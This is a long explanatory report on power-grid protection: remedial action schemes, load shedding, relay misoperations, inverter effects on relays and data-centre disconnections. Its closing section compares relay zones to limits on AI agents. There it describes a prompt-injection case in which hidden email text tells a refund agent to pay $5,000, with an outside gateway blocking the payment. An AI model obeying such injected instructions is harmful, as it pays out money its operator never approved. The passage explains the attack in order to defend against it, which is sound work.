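Albustami and Taha propose a check that treats a relay trip as a disturbance in its own right. For each possible next event, such as losing a plant or reconnecting a line, their method calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the following moments. It then predicts which relays will trip and looks for a fast change in reactive power that would prevent those trips. They tested the method on four standard networks and on a simulated 2,000-busbar grid that reproduces the Spanish mechanism. The method flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time the relays take to act.

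These results come from simulations. The method also requires data on where each relay measures and how its owner has set it. Without that data, it can only mark a plant's safety as impossible to confirm. On the morning of the blackout, this would have applied to many of the rooftop panels, whose output neither Red Eléctrica nor the distribution companies could monitor.

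## Schemes that act across the whole system

Some dangers, like those in Ohio and Spain, do not lie within any single protection zone. If a major corridor (a group of lines that carries power from one region to another) is disconnected, its power shifts at once to other lines, which have no fault but may lack the capacity to carry it. If generation falls short of demand, the frequency drops across the whole connected grid. Generators in one region can also fall out of step with those in another, even though every machine may still be in working order. Fixing these problems requires changing generation, demand or the layout of the network, sometimes hundreds of miles from the original fault.

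Remedial action schemes, also called special protection systems or system integrity protection schemes, act automatically. The US Energy Association's *Workshop on Special Protection Systems for Transmission Operations and Emergencies* (2009) defines them as systems that detect abnormal or predetermined conditions and take corrective action beyond isolating the faulty equipment.

*System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* (Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes event-based schemes, which respond to a discrete event such as a breaker opening, from response-based schemes, which respond to a measured quantity such as frequency.

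### The Pacific intertie, from arming to trip

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, runs much of the transmission grid in the north-western United States. Its engineers explained their schemes at the 2009 workshop, starting with a small one at Jones Canyon substation, where four wind farms totalling about 400 MW connect to two 230 kV lines. If either line opens, the scheme disconnects the wind farms immediately. If one of the lines is overloaded for more than 5 seconds, the scheme warns the wind farms, and it disconnects them if the overload is still there after 30 seconds.

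A much larger scheme protects the California–Oregon Intertie, three 500 kV lines that link the north-west to California. If lines open when the intertie is carrying heavy flows south, the northern generators can no longer send out all their power and may lose synchronism. The scheme disconnects some of them before that happens.

1. **Arming.** Engineers have already calculated how much generation to disconnect at each level of flow. At 3,200 MW, their table requires 1,500 MW. A dispatcher, on duty day and night, selects generators that add up to this amount. If the flow changes and the table requires a different amount, an alarm tells the dispatcher to adjust the selection.
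2. **Detection.** Two controllers monitor 42 lines, with a signal from each end of every line. The logic looks for particular combinations, such as the loss of both lines running south from Grizzly substation in Oregon. For some lines it also checks relays that detect a disturbance in the power flow, so that one false signal does not trip generators.
3. **Selection.** The combination of lost lines determines whether the "high" or the "low" version of the scheme operates. Each disconnects a different amount of generation.
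4. **Action.** The controllers send trip signals to the armed generators, at dams such as Grand Coulee and John Day. To keep the grid in step, the response has to come within 8 to 30 cycles, or 0.13 to 0.5 seconds.

These are some of the values in the table for the high version:

| Flow south on the intertie | Generation to arm |
|---|---|
| 2,800 MW | 300 MW |
| 3,000 MW | 900 MW |
| 3,200 MW | 1,500 MW |
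| 3,400 MW | 2,100 MW |
| 3,600 to 4,800 MW | 2,700 MW |

Bonneville Power Administration's *Talking Points on RAS Arming and Ability to Schedule Generator Interconnection Projects* (2008) gives a limit of 2,700 MW on the generation that can be armed at one time. Unlike a line relay, the scheme has this authority only when the power flow requires it. Over one three-year period, Bonneville armed the high version 47 percent of the time, and the monthly figure ranged from 10 to almost 100 percent.

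The scheme can also connect a "brake" at Chief Joseph Dam, a resistor that absorbs 1,400 MW. The workshop slides show a simulation of a three-phase fault at Grizzly with 3,200 MW flowing south. With no action, the grid becomes unstable. Disconnecting 600 MW of generation after eight cycles keeps the grid stable but leaves the frequency low. Connecting the brake for half a second keeps the grid stable at normal frequency, because the resistor absorbs about 700 megajoules that would otherwise have accelerated the generators, and all the generators stay in service.

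When the north-west is importing power, the scheme disconnects customers instead, including aluminium smelters that buy interruptible power.

Bonneville duplicates the whole arrangement. Each of the two controllers contains three computers that vote two-out-of-three, and the communication paths are physically separate. The western rules require these circuits to be available 99.95 percent of the time, which allows each one more than four hours of outage a year.

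### Load shedding without communication

Underfrequency load shedding needs no signals from other substations, because each relay measures the frequency at its own substation. As the frequency falls, relays at many substations disconnect blocks of customers in stages. NERC describes these programmes as a last resort.

The north-eastern edition of NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* sets these stages for companies with at least 100 MW of peak demand, on a 60 Hz grid:

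| Stage | Frequency falls to | Time to disconnect | Share of the company's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 2 | 59.3 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 3 | 59.1 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 4 | 58.9 Hz | 0.3 s | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 5 | 59.5 Hz | 10 s | 2 to 3% |

Suppose an area with 10,000 MW of demand separates from the grid with only 8,800 MW of generation. At 59.5 Hz, the first stage disconnects about 700 MW of demand. This leaves a shortfall of 500 MW, so the frequency keeps falling, but more slowly. At 59.3 Hz, the second stage disconnects another 700 MW. Generation now exceeds demand by 200 MW and the frequency recovers, so the third and fourth stages never operate. The fifth stage is for cases where the frequency stops falling but stays below 59.5 Hz.

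Frequency thresholds set the order of the stages, much as time delays do for overcurrent relays. The first four stages together disconnect about 28 percent of demand, slightly more than the 25 percent shortfall that NERC specified as a design condition in an earlier version of its continent-wide standard. In Western Australia, which has a 50 Hz grid, AEMO (2023) requires five stages of 15 percent each, between 48.75 and 47.75 Hz, which together could disconnect three-quarters of demand.

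The order works only if generators stay connected while the load shedding takes effect. The north-eastern standard therefore limits how early a generator's underfrequency relay may trip. If an older plant in New York or New England can't meet the limit, its owner must arrange extra load shedding within 5 percent of the plant's average output.

A local event can also trip a relay when there is no shortage. When a substation loses its supply, large motors keep turning for a moment and generate a voltage whose frequency falls as they slow down. Engineers prevent these false trips by blocking the relay when the voltage is too low.

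Bonneville's load-shedding relays are always in service, and nobody can switch them on or off remotely. This avoids arming errors and communication failures, but the relays can't adapt to circumstances. The percentages in the standard refer to peak demand, so at other times the relays disconnect only roughly the intended share. Relays like these also can't detect whether shedding load is the right remedy, and in Spain in 2025 load shedding made the overvoltage worse.

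Load shedding has worked well when the problem was a simple shortage of generation. Vaiman, Hines and colleagues (2013), an IEEE task force on cascading failures, describe a 2008 event in Britain in which two large generators tripped within two minutes and others followed. The frequency fell from its normal 50 Hz to 48.795 Hz before load shedding stopped the decline. The relays disconnected 1.5 percent of demand instead of the expected 6.5 percent, and the operator began restoring supplies within 20 to 40 minutes.

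### Splitting the grid on purpose

If generators in two regions are about to lose synchronism, the best remaining option may be to separate the regions before power swings damage equipment or trip lines at random. As in 2003, each resulting island can survive only if its generation and demand roughly match, so it matters a great deal where the grid splits.

The western American grid forms a ring, with the California–Oregon Intertie on one side. If all three of the intertie's lines open during heavy exports, their power shifts to the other side of the ring, through the Rocky Mountain states. One boundary there consists of six lines at 115 to 345 kV. *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2026), a list posted by Alberta's grid operator, AESO, includes a scheme that splits the west into a northern and a southern island, starting the separation at Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona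 and New Mexico meet. The northern island then has too much generation and the southern island too little. Dropping generators in the north and shedding load in the south can correct this.

Bonneville's engineers do not consider the loss of all three lines a credible event when everything is in service. They describe the separation scheme as a safety net.

During the 2003 blackout, the eastern grid split in a way that nobody had planned. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 177 and 207 miles long, tripped in zone 1 because distance relays on long lines have large trip regions, which a power swing can easily enter. Other lines then tripped, and the north-east separated from the rest of the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that the split cut the north-east off from about 3,700 MW of generation that had been supplying it. The north-eastern island was therefore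 short of power from the start.

### When schemes act wrongly

A New Brunswick Power remedial action scheme called "Loss of Line 3001" misoperated in the same blackout. It was meant to disconnect generation if the 345 kV link between Canada's Maritime provinces and New England failed. When the power surge arrived, the scheme disconnected 380 MW of generation, although the link stayed intact. The Task Force attributed the misoperation to the surge and the accompanying rise in frequency.

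The mistake may have done little harm, since a high frequency means there is too much generation, and most of the Maritimes kept their power. But the scheme had responded to the expected effects of losing the line while the line was still in service. Bonneville makes this kind of error less likely by using signals from both ends of each line and, for some lines, separately checking the power flow.

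On the hot afternoon of 8 September 2011, a 500 kV line tripped, and two schemes in southern California made the disturbance worse by operating one after the other. The disturbance lasted 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico without power (FERC/NERC, 2012).

- The Imperial Irrigation District, a utility east of San Diego, had a scheme to protect a transformer on what had once been its only connection with San Diego's utility. According to Vaiman and colleagues, nobody had updated the scheme after a second connection was built. It tripped generation that was supplying San Diego and then opened the line between the two utilities.
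- San Diego now drew more power through its remaining route, past the San Onofre nuclear station. The current exceeded the 8,000 A limit of a second scheme, which opened all five lines on that route. San Diego lost its last supply, and the nuclear units tripped unexpectedly because the scheme was poorly coordinated with their own protection.

Both schemes operated as designed. The regional reliability coordinator and California's grid operator did not know that the San Onofre scheme existed, so they could not have allowed for it. FERC (2012) recommended that companies periodically study all such schemes together.

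The failure rate of these schemes is harder to estimate. Madani, Novosel and colleagues (2010), in *IEEE PSRC Report on Global Industry Experiences With System Integrity Protection Schemes*, surveyed utilities about their experience, but many schemes operate too rarely to give a useful failure rate. If a scheme has worked correctly ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Estimates therefore also have to draw on testing and calculation, yet Malmer and colleagues found that few Nordic companies assess the probability of failure before they install a new scheme.

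### Approval from outside the company

A remedial action scheme in North America needs outside approval, whereas an owner can choose ordinary relay settings through its own process as long as it consults its neighbours. The rules are in NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), which FERC approved in 2017. Henneberg and Erwin explain in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that FERC had found earlier standards unenforceable, partly because they left regional bodies to "fill in the blank".

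The region's reliability coordinator must review a scheme before its owner puts it into service, changes how it functions or retires it. The coordinator normally has four months for the review, and the owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator identifies. A planning coordinator then checks at least once every five years that the scheme still solves the problem it was built for and does not interact badly with other schemes or relays.

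The five-year evaluation also limits the harm a scheme may do:

- If one component malfunctions and the scheme operates by mistake, the grid must remain stable, with no cascading outages and with currents and voltages within their limits.
- If one component fails when the scheme should operate, the grid must still perform as well as the planning rules require for that event.

Two-out-of-three voting, as in Bonneville's controllers, helps to meet both conditions.

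The owner must analyse each operation or failure to operate within 120 days and test the scheme at least every six years. If any of these checks reveals a defect, the owner has six months to submit a plan to correct it.

A scheme counts as "limited impact" if it cannot cause or contribute to cascading, instability or uncontrolled separation, whether it operates by mistake or fails to operate. Such a scheme is exempt from the two single-component conditions, and its owner needs to test it only every 12 years. The Jones Canyon scheme might qualify, since the grid can probably withstand the loss of 400 MW of wind power.

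Vaiman and colleagues counted more than 190 schemes in the western grid and reported that 62 percent were local under WECC's classification. If a local scheme fails, the grid should lose less than 300 MW of demand and less than 1,000 MW of generation. Another 31 percent were wide-area schemes, and 7 percent were safety nets.

The hardest part of the evaluation is probably the check for interactions. With 190 schemes, there are almost 18,000 pairs. The schemes in most pairs are too far apart to affect each other, but the San Diego blackout involved two schemes whose owners had not examined them together. Five years is also a long time between evaluations if a new line or power plant changes the conditions a scheme was designed for.

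### In place of a new line

The main argument for these schemes is that they let existing lines carry more power. On a long 500 kV line, voltage problems can begin at 800 to 1,400 MW, although the conductors could carry 2,100 to 4,000 MW before overheating. A scheme that responds fast enough lets operators use some of that difference. Bonneville's engineers put the southward limit of the California–Oregon Intertie at 4,800 MW with its schemes and 1,100 MW without them. Building new lines to carry the other 3,700 MW would take years and cost far more than controllers and communication links.

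According to a presentation at the 2009 workshop, the links between Soviet regional grids could not withstand the loss of any one element, so planners similarly relied on automatic emergency controls and spent less on lines. Norway's grid operator, Statnett, now has hundreds of schemes, mostly to prevent overloads. Sweden's operator is adding schemes that disconnect generation, mainly so it can connect more wind farms.

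The extra capacity depends on the scheme working. If the intertie is carrying 4,800 MW and the scheme fails after a major line loss, the result could be much worse than at 1,100 MW. Malmer and colleagues therefore argue that a scheme the grid relies on should be at least as reliable as the equipment that clears faults. Bonneville limits the risk by monitoring its schemes continuously and reducing the permitted flow if one misoperates and is not repaired in time. This helps only when someone notices the failure, and an outdated setting may not raise an alarm.

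Having many schemes also makes the grid harder to operate. *An operations view of special protection systems* (Nielsen, Coultes and colleagues, 1988) made this complaint, and Norway's experience supports it. Norway's grid operator, Statnett, changes the settings of its schemes about 2,000 times a year, largely by hand, and worries about the growing complexity. It still considers the schemes necessary and wants to automate the changes. Finland's operator is dismantling an old scheme that no longer suits its grid. Elsewhere, operators may hesitate to remove a scheme they don't fully understand, in case it is still needed.

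An event-based scheme responds only to the events in its logic, whereas a new power line also helps in disturbances that nobody predicted. A scheme therefore makes most sense where a few known events set the limit and no other scheme is likely to respond to the same disturbance. Similarly, the utility E.ON does not want these schemes for now in the meshed part of its Swedish network, where power can take many paths and the order in which several schemes would act is hard to predict.

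## How distributed generation and inverters undermine relay settings

Engineers set overcurrent and distance relays for the currents they expect faults to produce. On a distribution feeder, which carries power from a substation to local customers, they have traditionally assumed that current flows outward from the substation. Almost everywhere on the grid, they have also assumed that a short circuit draws many times the normal current. But generators along a feeder can send current back toward the substation, and the inverters that connect solar plants, batteries and many wind farms to the grid usually can't supply that much current to a short circuit. These changes can shrink or extend a relay's zone even when its settings stay the same.

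### A generator halfway along a feeder

Suppose a source supplies a feeder at 6,350 V from each phase to ground. The impedance is 2 Ω from the source to the feeder's midpoint, and another 2 Ω from the midpoint to a three-phase fault.

```
source ──[relay]── 2 Ω ──┬── 2 Ω ── fault
                         │
                        2 Ω
                         │
                     generator
```

Without the generator, the relay measures 6,350 ÷ 4 ≈ 1,590 A. Its setting is 1,200 A, so it trips.

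If a conventional generator of the same voltage is now connected at the midpoint, behind 2 Ω of its own, the two sources in parallel have a combined impedance of 1 Ω up to the midpoint, so the fault draws 6,350 ÷ 3 ≈ 2,120 A. Each source supplies half, so the relay measures only about 1,060 A and does not trip, although the total fault current has risen by a third. Engineers call this blinding. It happens because the generator raises the voltage at the midpoint, which reduces the current from the substation. Infeed makes distance relays underreach for the same reason.

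The relay may still act, but late. If the generator's own protection disconnects the generator, the current from the substation returns to 1,590 A and the relay starts timing.

An inverter causes less blinding than a conventional generator of the same size because it limits its current. If that current is in phase with the substation's, each ampere from the inverter lowers the relay's measurement by half an ampere. A plant limited to 240 A would lower the reading from 1,590 to 1,470 A, which is still enough to trip the relay. Blinding the relay would take about 775 A, which several plants on one feeder could together supply.

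A generator can also cause a healthy feeder to trip, which engineers call sympathetic tripping. Suppose the fault is on a neighbouring feeder, right beside the substation, and 1.5 Ω of line separates the generator's connection point from the busbar. The generator sends 6,350 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1,810 A backwards through its own feeder's relay, well above the 1,200 A setting. If the relays on both feeders have the same fixed delay, both feeders trip.

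Relays with inverse curves would probably avoid this. If the other 0.5 Ω is in the supply to the busbar, the faulty feeder's relay carries about 14,500 A. With the same setting and a time multiplier of 0.1, it trips in about 0.3 seconds, while the healthy feeder's relay would take 1.7 seconds. A directional relay removes the problem altogether, as it does on parallel lines.

### Fuses, reclosers and islands

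Many feeders have a recloser, a breaker that opens briefly for a fault and closes again in case the fault has cleared. Utilities often set its first opening to happen before the fuses on side branches can melt, so that a temporary fault does not blow a fuse. Suppose a fuse near the end of the feeder melts in 0.20 seconds at 1,590 A, and a recloser at the substation opens in 0.15 seconds.

With the generator connected, the fuse carries 2,120 A and melts in about 0.11 seconds. The recloser carries only 1,060 A, so it opens no sooner than before and probably later. The fuse melts first, so customers on that branch lose power until a crew replaces it, even if the fault lasted only a moment.

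A generator can also keep part of a feeder live after the substation breaker opens. This unintended island endangers repair crews, who may expect the line to be dead. It can feed a fault arc that would otherwise go out, and the breaker may later close while the island is out of step with the grid. Local generators may also supply too little current for the relays inside the island to detect a fault.

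Inverters reduce this risk by disconnecting when voltage or frequency is abnormal. *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (Slane and Mate, 2026) reproduces limits from IEEE 1547, the American standard for generators on distribution networks. An inverter must stop supplying power within 0.16 seconds if the voltage falls below 50 percent of normal or rises above 120 percent. Between 70 and 88 percent, it must keep supplying power for at least 0.7 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the voltage.

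Such limits are a compromise. Low voltage may mean that the inverter is in an island and should disconnect, but it also accompanies any severe fault on the transmission grid, when the grid needs the inverter to stay connected.

### Fault current that software controls

A conventional generator can feed a short circuit with five or more times its rated current. Slane and Mate put an inverter's contribution at about twice its rated current or less, because more would overheat its electronics. The current may spike to as much as five times the rated value, but only for a few milliseconds, until the controls respond. Many studies assume a lower limit, such as 1.2 times the rated current. At that limit, an overcurrent relay set to 150 percent of the inverter's rated current would never operate for a fault that only the inverter feeds.

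Software also controls the timing of the current relative to the voltage. Manufacturers treat this software as proprietary and often change it between models, so plants on the same grid may respond differently to the same fault. Engineers commonly receive a compiled model that predicts the current but doesn't show how the controls work. This makes a coordination study harder to trust, because the study depends on accurate predictions of fault current.

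Distance relays have trouble because the inverter's current is small and at an unfamiliar angle. Suppose an inverter plant is at A on the 40 Ω line from the earlier example, and a fault with a 2 Ω arc occurs at the far end. The plant supplies 1,000 A and the rest of the grid supplies 9,000 A, so the arc carries ten times the current that the relay measures. The 2 Ω arc therefore adds 20 Ω to the apparent impedance.

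If the two currents are in step, this extra 20 Ω is pure resistance, which can move the fault sideways out of the trip region. If the grid's current lags the plant's by 30 degrees, the arc also lowers the measured reactance, which many relays use to estimate distance, by 9 Ω. The fault's true reactance is about 39.4 Ω, but it appears to be 30.4 Ω, which is inside the zone 1 limit of about 31.5 Ω. A relay with a wide enough trip region would then trip at once for a fault outside its zone. If the grid's current leads by 30 degrees, the fault appears 9 Ω farther away.

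Directional relays often depend on negative-sequence current. A fault involving only one or two phases makes the three phase currents unequal, and negative-sequence current is the part of this imbalance whose phases peak in reverse order. A conventional generator responds to this current like a fixed, mostly inductive impedance, so the current's angle relative to the voltage shows which side of the relay the fault is on.

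An inverter may suppress negative-sequence current or supply it at a different angle than a synchronous generator would. A relay that relies on this current may then miss the fault or get its direction wrong. If it misses the fault, a permissive pilot scheme cannot quickly trip the far end of the line either.

Relays also use these angles to work out which phases are faulted. Slane and Mate describe simulations in which adding one or two inverters to a transmission network made relays misidentify the fault. Germany's grid code requires inverters to supply negative-sequence current, and supplying it corrected the error in some cases. In others, the inverter's current limit left too little negative-sequence current to help.

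### How relays perform near grid-forming inverters

Most inverters are grid-following, which means they track the grid's voltage and inject current to match it. Grid-forming inverters set a voltage themselves and can run without the rest of the grid. This makes them more like conventional generators, but they still have to limit their current.

In *Analysis and Enhancement of Incremental-Quantity-Based Distance Protection With Grid-Forming Inverters*, Johansson, Xing and colleagues (2026) simulated a relay between a 300 MW plant and a 100 km line at 220 kV. The relay's zone 1 covered 80 percent of the line. They tested three types of source, each with 54 three-phase faults that combined nine distances with six resistances from 0 to 15 Ω. The sources were a conventional generator, an inverter with a hard limit of 1.2 times rated current, and an inverter whose software limits the current by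 imitating an added inductance.

The study used an ordinary distance relay tuned to work reliably with the conventional generator. Near the inverters, the relay could miss close-in faults that had some resistance, especially with the hard limit. With the imitated inductance, it tripped for most of the faults at 90 and 99 percent of the line's length, beyond its zone 1 reach. Both points are still on the protected line, but these trips used up most of the margin that keeps zone 1 from extending into the next line.

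Johansson and colleagues also tested a relay that responds to changes in voltage and current. It subtracts the values of two cycles earlier from the present ones to isolate the effect of the fault, then uses the result to calculate how much the voltage has changed at the limit of its zone. For a solid fault exactly at the limit, the calculated change would equal the voltage there before the fault. It is larger for a nearer fault and smaller for a more distant one.

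Existing versions add up the difference over time and trip when the total passes a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the source. The proposed version trips if the total stays above zero for slightly longer than 10 milliseconds, the period of an oscillation that the inverters cause in the total.

| Source | Faults detected | Faults at 90% of the line and beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter with imitated inductance | Up to 15 Ω at 45% of the line, 10 Ω at 60%, 8 Ω at 75% | No trips |
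| Inverter with hard limit | Up to 8 Ω at 20% of the line, 5 Ω at 70% | Tripped wrongly at 2 Ω |

With the hard limit, both the ordinary relay and the new one missed a 10 Ω fault at the middle of the line. The new rule is a clear improvement in these simulations, but the simulations cover only one line and only balanced faults, and most real faults are unbalanced.

Taylor and Domínguez-García calculate every impedance a relay could measure for a fault on its line, given the actual mix of generators and inverters nearby, and use that set as the trip region. They also design small signals for inverters to inject, such as negative-sequence current, so that no measurement could fit two different situations. Their model treats each inverter as a simple current source, a simplification they call crude.

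### Plants and data centres that disconnect themselves

The larger losses so far have come from protection inside power plants and data centres. In each case below, the grid's relays cleared the fault normally, but the brief disturbance caused equipment elsewhere to shut down.

| Date and place | Initiating fault | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2016, southern California | One, cleared in 41 ms | 1,178 MW of solar |
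| 9 May 2021, near Odessa, Texas | One, cleared within 50 ms | 1,340 MW, of which 1,112 MW was solar |
| 10 July 2024, Virginia | Six on one line in 82 s, each cleared within 66 ms | About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand |
| 22 July 2026, Virginia | One, cleared normally | About 3,800 MW of data-centre demand |

The 2016 event began when the Blue Cut wildfire caused a short circuit on a 500 kV line. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), about 700 MW tripped because inverters calculated the frequency from a voltage wave that the fault had distorted. They were set to trip within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz or less, but the grid's true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

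Many manufacturers had misread a NERC standard as requiring an instant trip at 57 Hz, when it only allowed one. The remedy was to add a short delay before tripping so that the distortion could pass.

Another 450 MW or so was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is abnormal. Output took about two minutes to recover. Once Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator knew what to look for, they identified eleven such events between August 2016 and May 2017.

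NERC issued alerts and guidelines, but *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), by NERC and Texas RE, the reliability body for Texas, describes many of the same problems. A surge arrester failed at a gas-fired plant, and solar plants up to 200 miles away reduced their output. Some inverters could no longer track the grid's phase, and others tripped on brief overvoltage. A fault near Odessa in June 2022 caused a larger loss of generation.

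The investigators found that owners had commonly set their protection to match the curve in NERC's standard instead of their equipment's limits. Several could not say what it was meant to protect. Auditors checked the paperwork, so a plant could pass an audit and still trip when it should have stayed connected. Owners also did not have to report these trips as misoperations, so the misoperation rates given earlier would not include them.

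The problem continued in 2024. NERC and WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* covers four events from that year, including the loss of 1,046 MW of solar and wind power on 25 March. Relays had correctly cleared the initiating fault in all four events.

Data centres have a similar weakness on the demand side. When the voltage dips, their backup systems take over within milliseconds, and most can return to the grid just as quickly. But NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that some systems also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move the data centre to backup power until someone switches it back by hand.

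In July 2024, a damaged 230 kV line in Virginia reclosed onto its fault several times. About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. The line's reclosing and the loads' dip counters each followed their settings, but nobody had coordinated them. NERC suggests that utilities consider sensitive loads when they configure reclosing. Utilities and load owners would need to exchange settings, as neighbouring relay owners already do.

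The July 2026 event was the largest of its kind PJM had experienced. A first group of data centres, drawing 2,970 MW, disconnected after a fault on another 230 kV line. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which disconnected a second group. This resembles the chain of disconnections in Spain in 2025, although here it stopped after two steps. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. A PJM official said the data centres "are disconnecting too early", though a data centre that does so protects its own computers and leaves the grid to deal with the imbalance.

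### Which remedies are in use

| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Differential protection | In wide use |
| Rules that plants must stay connected | Federal approval in the United States in 2025 |
| Fault current specified by IEEE 2800 | Published in 2022; binding only where an authority adopts it |
| Grid-forming inverters | In use, mostly on small grids |
| Settings groups | Available in relays; continuous automatic recalculation is still research |
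| New distance characteristics described above | Simulation and theory |

Differential protection is the most dependable of these because it works with any kind of source. In the example with 1,000 A from the inverter and 9,000 A from the grid, the operating current is at least 8,000 A and the average is 5,000 A, so the ratio is at least 160 percent even if the two currents are 180 degrees apart. If inverters supply 1,000 A from each end, a relay with a 25 percent slope still trips unless the currents are more than about 166 degrees apart.

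Differential relays can still miss a fault if their minimum operating current is set too high. A minimum of 1,200 A, like the one used earlier to guard against a lost signal, would keep a relay from tripping for a fault fed only by an inverter limited to 1,100 A. To catch that fault, the utility would have to rely on another check for lost signals. Utilities would still need distance relays for backup.

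Requiring plants to supply the right fault current makes existing relays more useful. During an unbalanced fault, IEEE 2800 requires inverter plants on transmission grids to supply negative-sequence current that leads the corresponding voltage by 90 to 100 degrees, much as a conventional generator would. Slane and Mate note that the standard does not bind American grid operators unless a state or local authority requires it. The standard also allows some exceptions by agreement, and an inverter still cannot supply more current than its electronics can carry.

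The United States has gone further in requiring plants to stay connected. NERC's *PRC-029-1* (2024) makes owners responsible for both a plant's design and its operation during a disturbance, which addresses the complaint that auditors had checked only documents. FERC approved it in July 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* reports that two companion standards had also been approved by then. One requires plants to record disturbances. The other requires owners to identify unexpected losses of at least 20 MW and 10 percent of a plant's rating that occur within four seconds, so events like Odessa should no longer go unreported.

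Owners can request exemptions from the standard. FERC has asked for an assessment of how these exemptions affect reliability, according to NERC's *Statement on FERC July Open Meeting*. If many older plants receive exemptions, the standard will do less to address the equipment that caused the problem.

Rules for data centres are a few years behind. FERC ordered NERC in July 2026 to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year, but PJM expects rules requiring data centres to stay connected to arrive only in 2027. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes drafts that would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. PJM (2026) has proposed its own requirements for existing and future sites. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that both organisations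 sent proposals to FERC in November.

Grid-forming inverters, which are in service on Kauai in Hawaii, can support voltage and frequency during a disturbance. They help relays less, as Johansson and colleagues' results show. They may also keep an isolated part of the network energized when the utility believes it is dead.

Settings groups deal most directly with blinding. In the feeder example, a relay could use a setting of 1,200 A when the generator is disconnected and 900 A when it is connected. The 900 A setting is low enough to detect the 1,060 A fault, and it is usually safe because the generator supplies part of the load, so less current flows through the relay.

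But suppose customers draw 950 A, of which the generator supplies 300 A. If the generator trips, the current through the relay jumps from 650 to 950 A. Unless the relay switches settings groups before its delay ends, it disconnects a healthy feeder. An engineer also has to check the grading for every combination of groups. That is manageable with one generator and two groups, but ten generators that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations.

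## Dividing an AI system's authority to act into bounded zones

Engineers can state a relay's authority exactly, because they can list the breakers it is wired to and the conditions in which it will open them. The equivalent for an AI agent is its scope of authority, meaning the systems it may act on and the actions it may take there without asking. Developers often express this scope as written instructions to the agent, which are like a relay's settings. A wrong setting can make a relay trip at the wrong moment, but it can't make the relay open a breaker it isn't wired to. An agent has a zone like a relay's only if something outside the agent enforces its limits, as the wiring does for the relay.

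Nobody appears to have proposed the whole relay model, with its zones, delays and backup, for AI agents. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) borrows the term "circuit breaker" for a method that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful output. That method works inside the model and has no zones. The comparison below is therefore original reasoning, except where it cites a source.

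### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege.

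A relay's wiring also happens to satisfy two other principles from the same paper: a system should check every access, and it should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A payroll program reads the same files every month, so an administrator can list them. Someone who asks an agent to research a question usually doesn't know which websites have the answer, which is often why they use an agent. The agent fails at legitimate work if its list of permissions is too short, but a list long enough for any task that might come up hardly limits it. Protection engineers would recognise this as the conflict between dependability and security.

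### Scoping by task, credential and time

Some tasks are narrow enough for a firm boundary. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds.

| Part of a relay's zone | Counterpart for an AI agent | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers the relay can trip | Systems the agent can access | Order records and the payment system |
| Opening, the only action | Actions it may take there | Reading orders and paying refunds |
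| Settings | Conditions for acting without asking | Up to $50 per refund and $1,000 per day |
| Current transformers at the edges | A record of every request the agent sends out | The gateway's log |

The gateway is a separate program that holds the key to the payment system, so the agent can only send it requests.

1. The agent requests a $40 refund.
2. The gateway checks the agent's credential, which the shop issued for this customer's case and which expires after an hour.
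3. The gateway checks that the credential covers refunds and that the amount is within both limits.
4. It pays the refund and records it. If any check fails, it refuses.

Suppose a customer's email contains hidden text telling the agent to pay $5,000, an attack known as prompt injection. A written instruction never to exceed $50 might not help, because the agent reads both and may follow the wrong one. The gateway blocks the $5,000 payment either way. It would still allow twenty fraudulent $50 refunds a day, so the boundary limits the daily loss to $1,000 but doesn't improve the agent's decisions.

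Two recent papers develop parts of this arrangement. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the protocols that let people give one website limited access to their account on another, so that a service can check who authorised an agent and for what. It also describes how to turn a user's plain-language permissions into rules that software can enforce and auditors can inspect. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that an agent passing work to another agent should hand on only a subset of its own permissions, so that authority shrinks along the chain.

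*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the flow of data as well as access to tools. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a policy. In a standard set of simulated office tasks, the system completed 77 percent with provable security, while an undefended one completed 84 percent. That seems a modest loss, although a model could mostly plan these tasks in advance.

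An agent's scope and how often it must ask for approval are separate choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator, who directs everything, to observer, who only watches. The refund agent could run with only an observer and still have a very small scope.

### The Medicare portal

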